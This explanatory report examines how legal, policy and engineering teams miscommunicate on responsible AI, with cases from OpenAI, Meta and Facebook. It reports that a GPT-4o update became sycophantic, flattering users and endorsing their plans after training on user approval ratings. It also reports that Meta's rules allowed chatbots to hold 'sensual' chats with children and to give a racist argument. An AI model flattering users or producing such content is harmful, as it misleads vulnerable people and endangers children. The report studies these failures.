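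According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the agency's interpretive parts of the guidelines and take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had reached the White House for review. On the agenda's timetable, the guidelines would still be in effect in early December 2026. Other agencies could keep their own interpretations after the rescission.

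Disparate impact liability will outlast the guideline, at least for now, because it rests on a statute. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains that the Justice Department's opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Applicants can therefore still bring these claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). An engineer who hears that the government has abolished the four-fifths rule could easily make the mistake of thinking that the 0.73 no longer matters.

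### Bias

To a statistician, bias is consistent error in one direction. A scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Public policy staff are more likely to hear the word from a politician who thinks a chatbot favours the other party. To a lawyer, the word suggests discrimination, which depends on who did what and why.

Xiang and Raji (2019) found in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that machine learning papers often use "discrimination" to mean an unjustified correlation between a protected characteristic, such as race, and some result. US statutes define it mainly through motive, intent and causation. Machine learning researchers also often use "disparate treatment" for any model that takes a protected characteristic as an input, whereas in law the main question is whether someone acted with discriminatory intent,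 which software can't have.

These differences in meaning affect whether engineers may use data on race and sex. A cautious lawyer may want to keep such data out of the company's systems because it could look like evidence of intent to discriminate. But data scientists need it to measure the gap between groups. Leaving it out of the model doesn't make the model neutral, since other inputs can carry the same information. Years of unbroken employment, for example, may partly reveal an applicant's sex.

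Xiang and Raji describe officials making the same mistake. In 2019, the US housing department proposed protecting companies from disparate impact claims if their algorithms did not use protected characteristics or close substitutes. Statistically, leaving out those inputs doesn't show that an algorithm has no causal link to unequal results.

Lawyers and engineers may also disagree about whether "removing bias" is legal. Engineers tend to see the 36 extra invitations for group B as a correction. If A and B are racial groups, a lawyer may see people receiving interviews because of their race. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion test because no black candidate would have won promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for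 disparate impact.

Legal scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* limits changes to algorithms. Xiang and Raji note that some read it narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test and most people assessed by an algorithm have not. The Office of Legal Counsel reads it much more broadly, arguing that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that reading, the higher false positive rate for both groups would also be suspect if the company adopted it to raise the ratio.

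Engineers often describe protected groups as minorities or marginalised people. But US law on race and sex protects majority and minority groups alike, and white men have brought several of the leading cases. A test that checks only whether a minority does worse than the majority therefore covers about half of what the lawyer needs.

### Risk

A risk is always a risk to someone, but colleagues often don't say whom they mean. In the hiring example, the risk to applicants is that the original screen rejects 200 of the 1,000 who are qualified. The lawyer is more likely to focus on the 0.73, because it could help a plaintiff. Watkins and colleagues put the possible regulatory fines at eight digits. Sales staff may worry that 100 of the 900 interviews go to unqualified people, or that fixing any of these problems will delay the launch.

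These risks can change independently. The federal legal risk from the hiring tool probably fell during 2026, because the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. But the tool would still reject the same applicants. If a launch form has one box for "risk", a lawyer could honestly lower the rating from high to medium, and an engineer could take this to mean that the tool had become less harmful.

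Even the legal part is hard to express as one rating. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex. Private lawsuits also continue.

Data scientists also use "risk" to mean a predicted probability, regardless of how bad the event would be. COMPAS produced a risk score in this sense, based on the chance of re-arrest. A judge could easily take "high risk" to mean dangerous, though the police also re-arrest people for minor offences. A form with fields for the event, the people it would harm, and separate ratings of likelihood and severity would prevent much of this confusion. The company would still have to decide how much harm to applicants justifies a delay.

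### Safety

At large technology companies, "safety" can refer to three kinds of work. Trust and safety staff often use it to mean content moderation, such as removing harassment, fraud and material that exploits children. Engineers may mean product reliability, meaning that a system works as intended and doesn't hurt anyone if it fails. At companies that build the most capable models, it can also mean preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against its developers' wishes.

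The skills for these jobs overlap only partly. Moderation specialists know how people evade rules, reliability engineers know how systems break, and people who study catastrophic risk may spend months on behaviour that no customer has seen. Commercial staff add another meaning when they promise customers that a product is "safe", which may refer to anything from data security to a chatbot that won't embarrass the company.

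What a safety review covers depends on what the reviewing team means by "safety". If the hiring tool goes to all three teams, the moderation team finds no user posts to moderate, the reliability engineers see few crashes, and the catastrophic-risk team has no reason to worry about software that sorts job applications. Each can truthfully approve it, and a product manager could then tell customers that the tool has passed three safety reviews. But nobody has examined the gap between groups A and B, because the company treats it as a fairness problem.

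Researchers are similarly divided. AI safety research, in the narrow sense, focuses on how advanced systems might escape human control or cause disasters. AI ethics research deals more with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the effects on workers. The two fields have partly separate vocabularies, and some people in each think the other distracts from more important problems.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of AI researchers on both sets of concerns. In a sample of 98 researchers, 83 percent agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI research and development, and 82 percent agreed about economic inequality. Only 42 percent agreed about an existential threat to humanity. The two camps must still overlap, because these percentages mean that at least a quarter of the sample agreed about both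 discrimination and existential threat.

Those answers date from 2019, when AI systems were far weaker, and they came from volunteers on mailing lists, so today's figures could be very different. A survey of opinion also can't show how separate the two research communities are, which would take data on citations and co-authorship. The practical danger for a company is that it hires from one community, calls the new team's work "safety", and assumes the team also covers what the other community studies.

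### AI

Krafft and colleagues mainly studied what people mean by "AI". They sorted definitions into those that compare software with humans and those that compare it with an ideal standard, such as achieving a set goal as well as possible. In a second survey, 65 percent of 86 researchers preferred an example definition that used an ideal standard. The team also examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and nonprofit groups. Fifty-seven percent of the definitions in them emphasised human thought or behaviour, and 15 of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

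A word count showed the same pattern. The word "human" appeared in 62 percent of the definitions in policy documents and 28 percent of those that researchers wrote, though the second figure is based on only 18 definitions because the question was optional. Some of the policy documents came from companies, including Microsoft, so the difference can exist inside one firm.

Researchers agreed more about particular products than about definitions. In the first survey, 93 percent classed Apple's assistant Siri as AI and 80 percent classed automated licence plate readers as AI. None thought binoculars were AI. They were divided only on robot vacuum cleaners, which 60 percent considered AI. In an earlier study by some of the team behind the survey, city officials had not regarded licence plate readers as AI, although the devices rely on software that recognises characters in images. If a city passed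 a law on AI, those officials might not apply it to equipment that most researchers would class as AI.

Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions of AI based on human likeness would direct regulators to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. That argument is now partly out of date, because chatbots that hold a conversation and write software fit such a definition well. But older and simpler systems may now be more likely to be overlooked. A program that sorts job applications by a weighted score hardly looks like AI next to a chatbot, and a product team that sees it that way might never register it for responsible AI review, even though it affects who gets a job.

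Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The hiring tool clearly qualifies, but the definition also covers a lot of harmless software, so a company that adopts it needs another way to decide which products deserve close attention.

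Commercial staff have reasons to use the word "AI" loosely. Calling a product AI may help to sell it, while calling it "automation" or "analytics" may avoid extra checks. A company could advertise a tool as AI and describe it as ordinary software on an internal form, without anyone intending to deceive.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A company's public policy staff in Washington might therefore forward an agency's questions about its "Super Intelligence" products to the team that studies catastrophic risk, even though the agency is asking about software that ranks job applications.

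## At which steps of product development does joint work fail?

Joint work can fail at every step from choosing a problem to monitoring the released product, and a mistake at an early step often surfaces much later, in another team. The best descriptions come from five field studies published between 2018 and 2022. These studies predate today's generative models and deal mostly with data scientists, engineers and business staff, so applying them to lawyers or policy staff requires some extrapolation. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues helps show which of the problems have eased since.

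### Choosing the problem

A machine learning model has to predict something specific, called the target. Managers usually start with a vaguer goal, such as finding good applicants. They need to tell data scientists what "good" means and learn from them what the available data can support.

Passi and Barocas (2019) described one of these negotiations in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, and interviewed staff there more than 50 times. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted higher-quality leads.

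The staff changed their definition of quality as they ran into obstacles. They first agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance, so the model should match people to dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above that threshold.

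Every one of these changes was sensible, but together they altered who would benefit. The matching plan gave most people at least some chance of reaching a dealer, though it would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually turned down, but it would have shut out everyone below it, even where a dealer had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas don't say which version was fairer, and it isn't obvious. Their point is that the staff never explicitly debated it. (The company halted the project for lack of progress, so neither version affected any borrowers.)

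The hiring tool from earlier sections involves the same kind of choice. Passi and Barocas mention an employer who defines a good salesperson as the one with the highest predicted sales. That target can disadvantage a group whose sales figures are lower for reasons unrelated to ability, whose figures are less accurate, or whose sales are harder to predict from the data the company has. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of lenders who turn "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed loan payment. A lender can observe missed payments only among people it lent to, so it can learn little from its data about those it rejected.

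A lawyer who first sees the hiring tool at launch review gets test results for a target that someone else chose months earlier. Good results can mislead the lawyer if that target is a poor measure of whether an applicant is qualified, as in the previous section.

Problem formulation has improved. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams checking for bias in the training data and for likely effects on marginalised groups during this step. But documentation and fairness tools still concentrate on the finished model's output, so a team may discuss its choice of target and leave no record for the next department.

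### Setting requirements

Once a team has a target, the people building the model need to know what else it must do, such as how fast it must run and which groups it must treat alike. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about this and later steps. They checked their findings against earlier research and sent a draft to the interviewees, ten of whom replied and broadly agreed.

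Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and then designed a product around it, 13 started with the product, and two worked on both in parallel. Model builders in the first two groups often received vague requirements. Most requirements concerned accuracy, data security and privacy. Only two people on model teams said they had received any fairness requirements, and nine interviewees said fairness wasn't a concern for them yet. Model teams usually didn't feel responsible for testing fairness because nobody had asked for it.

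People can also set impossible requirements when they don't consult those who build the models. One interviewee described a project manager who wanted to claim that a product had no false positives. A screening tool could generally guarantee no false positives only by approving almost nobody.

These figures may overstate the problem at the largest companies, because only six of the 28 organisations were big technology firms, and such firms tended to have clearer processes. Interviewees also rarely mentioned work with legal experts.

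At large companies, the problem is that policies exist but engineers can't implement them. More than 100 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues report that policies, guidelines and tools are too abstract for real development work, and recent studies still report this. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by major technology companies, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

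For example, a company policy might state that "the hiring tool must not disadvantage any group". Before an engineer can test this, somebody has to make at least five decisions.

| Decision | A possible answer | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups? | Men and women, racial groups, people with career gaps | Lawyers and RAI practitioners |
| Which measure? | The selection-rate ratio and equalised odds | Lawyers and data scientists |
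| Which applicants? | Last year's applicants to a sample of customers | Sales staff and data scientists |
| How large a gap is acceptable? | A selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80 | Product managers, with legal advice |
| What happens if the tool fails? | No release without a named executive's approval | Senior managers |

No single function can fill in the whole table. If policy staff see the sentence as a finished requirement and engineers see it as a statement of values, neither group will try to fill it in. Engineers may then choose a measure because their software offers it, which is how some of them started using the 80 percent threshold described in the previous section.

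Policies are abstract partly because a company wants one rule to cover many products. A rule precise enough for ranking job applications would be useless for a chatbot. Someone has to work out the details for each product, but companies often assign no one to do it.

Many engineers don't see responsible AI work as theirs to do. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Interviewees often agreed that their work could cause harm, but they saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as outside their power, skills or job. Widder and Nafus argue that such guidelines assume an engineer working on one part of a system understands and controls the whole.

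### Preparing data

Model builders need the people who collect data to explain what each item means, how it got there and which people the data leaves out. Disagreements over training data were the most common complaint in the study by Nahar and colleagues. One product team supplied a spreadsheet with 50 rows and expected a model from it. In another case, a data scientist couldn't keep track of all the items other teams had added to a shared database, which had up to 10,000 per record. An internal data team declined to help another interviewee because the project's effect on profit was hard to measure.

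Written instructions didn't always solve the problem. One interviewee gave several labelling companies the same specification, but their labels differed widely because the specification was unclear. In a hiring tool, labellers might mark past applicants as "qualified" or "unqualified", and the model would learn from any disagreement about what "qualified" means.

A data scientist who doesn't know the business can also damage good data while trying to clean it. Passi and Jackson (2018) gave an example in *Trust in Data Science*, which reported more of the fieldwork behind the CarCorp study. The data scientist on the car loan project noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He thought people with such incomes wouldn't need a loan meant for borrowers with poor credit, and proposed fixing what he took for errors. In a meeting, two senior colleagues stopped him, and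 one explained that well-paid people can have debts or a past bankruptcy. The correction took a few seconds, but without it he might have removed thousands of real applicants.

Nobody stopped his later decision about the 500 threshold. Many leads had scores recorded only as a range of 476 to 525, so he couldn't tell which side of the threshold they were on, and he deleted them all. The model's score then rose to 76 percent, but he had left out the people closest to the threshold, for whom a prediction mattered most.

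Deleting borderline cases before testing could hide unfairness. Suppose the hiring tool judges clear cases correctly 90 percent of the time and borderline cases 55 percent of the time, and that borderline cases make up 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. If a data scientist deletes the borderline cases, the test report will show 90 percent accuracy for both groups. After release, the tool will be right for 83 percent of group A (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55) and 76 percent of group B (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 55). Every figure in the report would be correct, but a lawyer reading it would see equal treatment.

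Better records of the data would expose a deletion like this. According to Deng and colleagues, such records were often missing or improvised before about 2022 and have since become more standard. Some employers now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But standards still differ between teams, it is often unclear who owns the documents, and rapid model changes can make them outdated. The outside workers who label data have few ways to object when they think the instructions are biased.

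### Evaluating the model

Business, legal and policy staff need results they can base a decision on. Data scientists need those colleagues to say which of a model's mistakes matter most, because reducing one kind usually increases another.

Passi and Jackson followed a second project at the same company, on predicting which business customers would cancel a service. The data scientists had two models with "accuracy" of about 20 and 30 percent. A business analyst, who had expected 80 or 90 percent, was badly disappointed. "Accuracy" here meant the share of customers flagged as likely to leave who did leave, which statisticians normally call precision. Whether 30 percent is poor depends on how many customers leave overall. If only 5 percent do, a list on which 30 percent leave contains six times as many departing customers as a random list of the same length.

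The business's chief technology officer cared most about recall, the share of departing customers that the model identifies. His staff contacted roughly 2,700 customers a month, and he said a list of that length would be "gold" if it included all 500 who might leave. On the data scientists' measure, that list would score 19 percent (500 of 2,700), lower than either of the models that had disappointed people. The data scientists were tuning their models for specificity, the share of staying customers that a model correctly does not flag.

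These goals were different, but anyone involved could have called any of them accuracy. A project manager complained that business staff took "90% accuracy" to mean 90 percent confidence that the flagged customers would leave. That reading roughly matches the definition Passi and Jackson give, so some of the confusion may have been on the technical side. In a hiring tool, favouring recall protects qualified applicants and favouring precision saves recruiters' time, so data scientists shouldn't have to choose between them alone.

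The two business analysts approved a trial of the customer model because the factors that carried most weight in its predictions, which the data scientists had listed for them, matched what they already believed. Within minutes they called the results useful. The performance figures came up once in an hour-long meeting. This is a worrying way to judge fairness, because a model that has learned a company's existing prejudices will also look familiar.

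Careful teaching doesn't necessarily enable another team to apply technical terms to its own work. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten interview sessions with three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM, and on the slides and documents they used. The consultant had spent two to three days preparing three slides on precision and recall for another team. The audience came away understanding the terms better but still couldn't connect them to the effect on their business. In Carlile's terms, the consultant had crossed the syntactic boundary but not the semantic one.

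The other team also assumed that steady work on a model should steadily improve it, as with ordinary software. When a round of work brought no improvement, the consultant struggled to convince them that nothing had broken. These are the recollections of four people at one company. Piorkowski and colleagues didn't interview the people who had been shown the slides, who might have said that the presenters never asked them what they needed to decide.

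Deng and colleagues found the same difficulty in many later studies. Technical staff often lack training in explaining a fairness test to designers, managers and compliance officers, and people trained in ethics or law struggle to turn their principles into instructions that engineers can follow. Some technical staff don't understand the results themselves. In a 2023 study that the review describes, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to cite as proof that the model was fair.

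Part of the remedy is to report how many people are affected, and how, instead of rates. In the worked example of the previous section, a true positive rate of 80 percent for group B means that the tool turns away 80 of the group's 400 qualified applicants. A product manager can weigh that against a delay. But the data scientist still has to know that the manager is deciding about a delay, so the two need to talk before the test as well as after it.

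### Launch review

Reviewers depend on all the earlier steps. They need to know why the team chose its target, what it removed from the data, which tests it ran and which it skipped. If the record shows only a final score, a reviewer can't tell whether the team tested for a problem and didn't find it or never tested for it.

The five field studies contain little about formal reviews. The closest case is the car loan model, which the business team refused even to pilot because nobody could explain how the model reached its decisions. A project manager there recalled that the presentation amounted to asking "do you like these numbers?" The data scientist thought it was "not that important" to understand the individual decisions, and his director wanted the business to trust the model first and verify it in the pilot.

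The refusal shows that a review can work when the people who can reject a model feel free to do so. But these reviewers were judging whether the model would be useful to the business, and nobody present represented the borrowers. Given better numbers and a clearer explanation, they might have approved the model without discussing people with scores under 500.

In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often had to test for fairness or privacy problems on schedules set by product teams, which left time for only superficial checks. Some companies still leave this work until just before release, or after it. A reviewer who finds a bad target at that stage must ask engineers to redo months of work. Formal review boards are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to the teams building products.

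Companies also divide the review itself among several people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One owned the procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and reported on it to the company's leaders. Another ran safety tests before release and tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A third judged how serious each failure was under the company's policy. Detail can be lost each time a finding passes from one person to another, for instance if a tester records a disturbing conversation and the person who rates its severity sees only the category on the ticket.

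Having many reviewers can also weaken responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, it can become impossible to identify anyone who must answer for a bad outcome. The paper is about accountability in general, but the same problem could arise with the hiring tool's three safety reviews, described in the previous section.

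### Monitoring

After release, engineers need to learn how the product behaves with real users. Sales and support staff hear from customers and operations staff hold the usage data, but neither group necessarily knows how to recognise a failing model.

Only 11 of the 28 organisations studied by Nahar and colleagues collected any telemetry, meaning automatic records of how a product runs in use. These records belonged to the product or operations team, and the model builders couldn't always see them. Some model builders relied on colleagues to report problems, while others said those colleagues didn't know enough data science to give useful feedback.

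A similar gap appeared just before release. Several model teams believed their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model and checked its accuracy, and several product teams had no plan for testing the complete product, including the model. An accurate model can still do harm in a finished product, for example if the screen shows recruiters only the first ten names, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this.

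Complaints are a poor substitute for measurement. The hiring tool's customers are employers, so its support staff hear from recruiters who think the rankings are bad. They are much less likely to hear from a qualified applicant ranked 300th, who probably doesn't know the tool exists. Complaints could fall because the tool has become fairer, or only because recruiters have got used to it.

Deng and colleagues report progress here. Practitioners in recent studies increasingly record failures and user reports in internal databases, and some work with customer service and trust and safety teams to include them in formal audits. Companies also involve users more in testing, but they tend to do so after settling the main features, which makes it easier to correct a product than to reconsider it.

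### What generative models change

Generative models make most of these steps harder, particularly evaluation and monitoring, because they produce text, images or other open-ended output instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. The size of the effect is uncertain, since most studies in the review by Deng and colleagues concern older systems that classify or predict.

If the hiring company replaced its ranking with a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, somebody would have to decide what makes a paragraph unfair before data scientists could count the unfair ones. With the old tool, they only had to count how many people from each group it invited. An unfair paragraph might leave out a qualification, or describe men as "confident" and women as "abrasive" for the same behaviour. Lawyers, recruiters and RAI practitioners would all have something to contribute to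 the definition, and engineers can't automate the test without it.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, separate three decisions that people often run together: what quality to assess, how to measure it, and what score is good enough. They mention the Google team behind NotebookLM, which tried to judge whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. Ordinary rating scales proved inadequate, partly because humour depends so much on context. Fairness in a written summary probably depends on context just as much.

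The same request can also produce different text each time, so reading a few examples gives only limited assurance. If one summary in 500 contains an insulting remark, a tester who reads 100 has an 82 percent chance of seeing none, while an employer with 10,000 applicants would receive about 20 insulting summaries. Manual reading is nevertheless very common. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that only 36 percent had proper ways of evaluating products built on language models.

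Even when a test finds a fault, the team may not know who should fix it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people in early 2025 who worked on such products, mostly using models built by other companies. Many could collect test results but couldn't use them to make improvements. If a summary omits an applicant's degree, the part that retrieves documents may have missed a page, the written instructions may have called for brevity, or the model may have skipped the detail on its own. These parts can belong to an engineering team, a product policy team and an outside supplier. Each group could reasonably suspect the other two, and fixing one part can make another work worse.

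Engineers were already passing responsibility along such chains before generative models became common. One person Widder and Nafus interviewed had built a machine translation demo from ready-made parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software, because other people had written it. He also didn't think dealing with biased translations was his job, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and the client who deployed the service to be responsible. Each step in his reasoning was plausible, but it left nobody checking the translations.

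Widder and Nafus trace this habit to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Large systems depend on modularity, so companies can't just give it up. But it also makes it harder to know whether the data behind a component were biased, or how someone will eventually use the component, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

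A modern AI product may combine a model, a dataset and a safety filter from different suppliers with software from several internal teams. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses such a system may not know its risks. A supplier may know about a risk and keep it confidential, or may not have noticed it. The risk may also come from a combination of parts and may not appear until someone puts the system into use. Only the first is a failure to pass on information. Better communication between suppliers would do little about the second, and the third calls for testing the assembled product.

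Customers who want a problem fixed may have trouble finding the right company to ask. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure and each participant can plausibly blame another. The evidence may also be split between companies. Deng and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models may have no access to data from products built on them, while the developers of those products know little about how the models were made. To check the applicant summaries for bias, the model's supplier might need data on race and sex that only the employers hold, and the employers' lawyers may have told them not to share it.

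## What do documented cases show?

The field studies in the previous section mostly anonymise the companies they describe and contain little about how managers decide to release a product. Five public cases, at OpenAI, Meta, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), Google and Microsoft, help fill both gaps. The quality of the evidence varies. Journalists interviewed staff or read internal documents at OpenAI and Meta, while much of what is known about Google's failure and Microsoft's decision comes from the companies themselves.

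### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which can also include endorsing a user's doubts, anger or impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

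OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch a new version of a model. Staff tested each new version on fixed sets of questions, checked it for safety, and gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Experts also talked to the model in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". The results from the test questions and the A/B test were good, but some of the experts said the model felt slightly off.

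OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. So the company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in the blog entry *2nd May 2025*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over those impressions.

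The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because the test measured which answers users preferred, how they rated them and how much they used the chatbot. A model could do well on all of these either by being better or by flattering people. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to help decide whether it was good enough.

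Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat daily and weekly return rates as an important measure. According to four employees, users in an A/B test preferred one version of the chatbot and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after the chatbot's tone, thought that version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

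OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if staff used the word in the Slack channel but wrote only about tone in their test notes, though this is a guess. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

This case involved two different problems. The research on emotional reliance had not reached the release process, which is close to a silo. The people deciding on the launch knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the numbers. A sycophancy test might have quantified those doubts, and it was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

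OpenAI also says several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately may together have made the model sycophantic. This could well explain how the model went wrong, but not why the company released it after testers had objected. OpenAI may also have rushed the release, as it was under heavy commercial pressure, but neither account describes a deadline that forced this launch.

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. The rollback was only a partial fix, because the restored version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August, validated users less, and outside experts judged it safer.

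By October, Turley was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by year's end. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to a chatbot because it is useful. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those crises shouldn't be attributed to the April update alone, because it was in general use for only a few days.

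### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Acceptable answers included "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. The document prohibited some answers, such as those describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

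Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries a Reuters report on a Meta document containing these rules, along with Meta's reply. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children were erroneous and contradicted company policy, which prohibits sexualised role play between adults and minors. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone admitted that the company had enforced its policy inconsistently and said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged.

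Hendrix (2025) interviewed Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who obtained the document, in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*. Horwitz said Meta's position was that senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise such conversations. If so, the people who approved the document either missed the passages or saw them and didn't object.

A silo could have produced this result, but that is inference, because the Reuters report doesn't say who read which pages, what they were asked to check or whether anyone objected. For example, lawyers might have checked the document for liability, engineers for whether contractors could apply it, and public policy staff for its entries on politicians and celebrities. Each group could then have approved 200 pages after studying only some of them.

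The word "acceptable" may also have caused trouble. The document said that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. Horwitz explained to Hendrix that an acceptable answer was one that Meta would not adjust the model to prevent. An engineer could read "acceptable" as "low priority", while a colleague in public policy could read it as "the company approves". But the document also gave sample answers, including one to a child who says they are eight, with a note explaining why that answer was allowed, so anyone who read that page would have found it hard to misunderstand.

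Most of the evidence is against another possible explanation, that Meta copied its often permissive rules for users' posts. Horwitz was confident that Meta would not allow a human user to talk to a child that way. He also thought the chatbot rules on sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift were stricter than the rules for users. The writers had evidently thought about the difference between hosting content and producing it.

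Meta may instead have allowed these chats deliberately. Belanger (2025), in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, wrote that Meta allowed them "by design". Horwitz said that Meta built flirting into its digital companions and that the industry was rushing to find a money-making use for chatbots. He did not report that the people who approved the rules had discussed revenue.

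This one case refutes the belief that joint sign-off guarantees safety, but it can't show how often sign-off works, because harmful rules that reviewers delete never become news. How much each extra signature helps depends on whether the reviewers work independently. If four people each had an independent 50 percent chance of objecting to a passage, it would get past all of them about 6 percent of the time. If each assumed that another had read it closely, four signatures might offer little more protection than one.

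Meta had received at least one outside warning about its chatbots. After the Reuters report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office published a letter to Meta that cited an earlier letter about AI chatbots, from September 2023. Meta's public policy staff therefore probably knew that politicians were paying attention to the issue. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later added new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

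### Facebook's two meanings of fairness

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) draws on interviews with executives, current and former employees and outside experts. In April 2018 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led much of Facebook's work on machine learning, set up a five-person team to study how the company's algorithms affected society. It later became part of a larger team called Responsible AI. Early on, the team discussed ways to reduce polarisation, such as hiding extreme comments by default. It also hoped to become the place where Facebook evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke its guidelines.

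That September, three weeks after President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held his first meeting with Quiñonero since the team began. By the end of the meeting, bias in AI models was the team's top priority. The team received more money and staff, but never a mandate to change the systems that recommend posts and groups to users. Quiñonero told Hao that other teams were responsible for this work. When Facebook gave her a list of its other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, she found that no team had that mandate. Facebook replied that it spread the work among teams with the right expertise.

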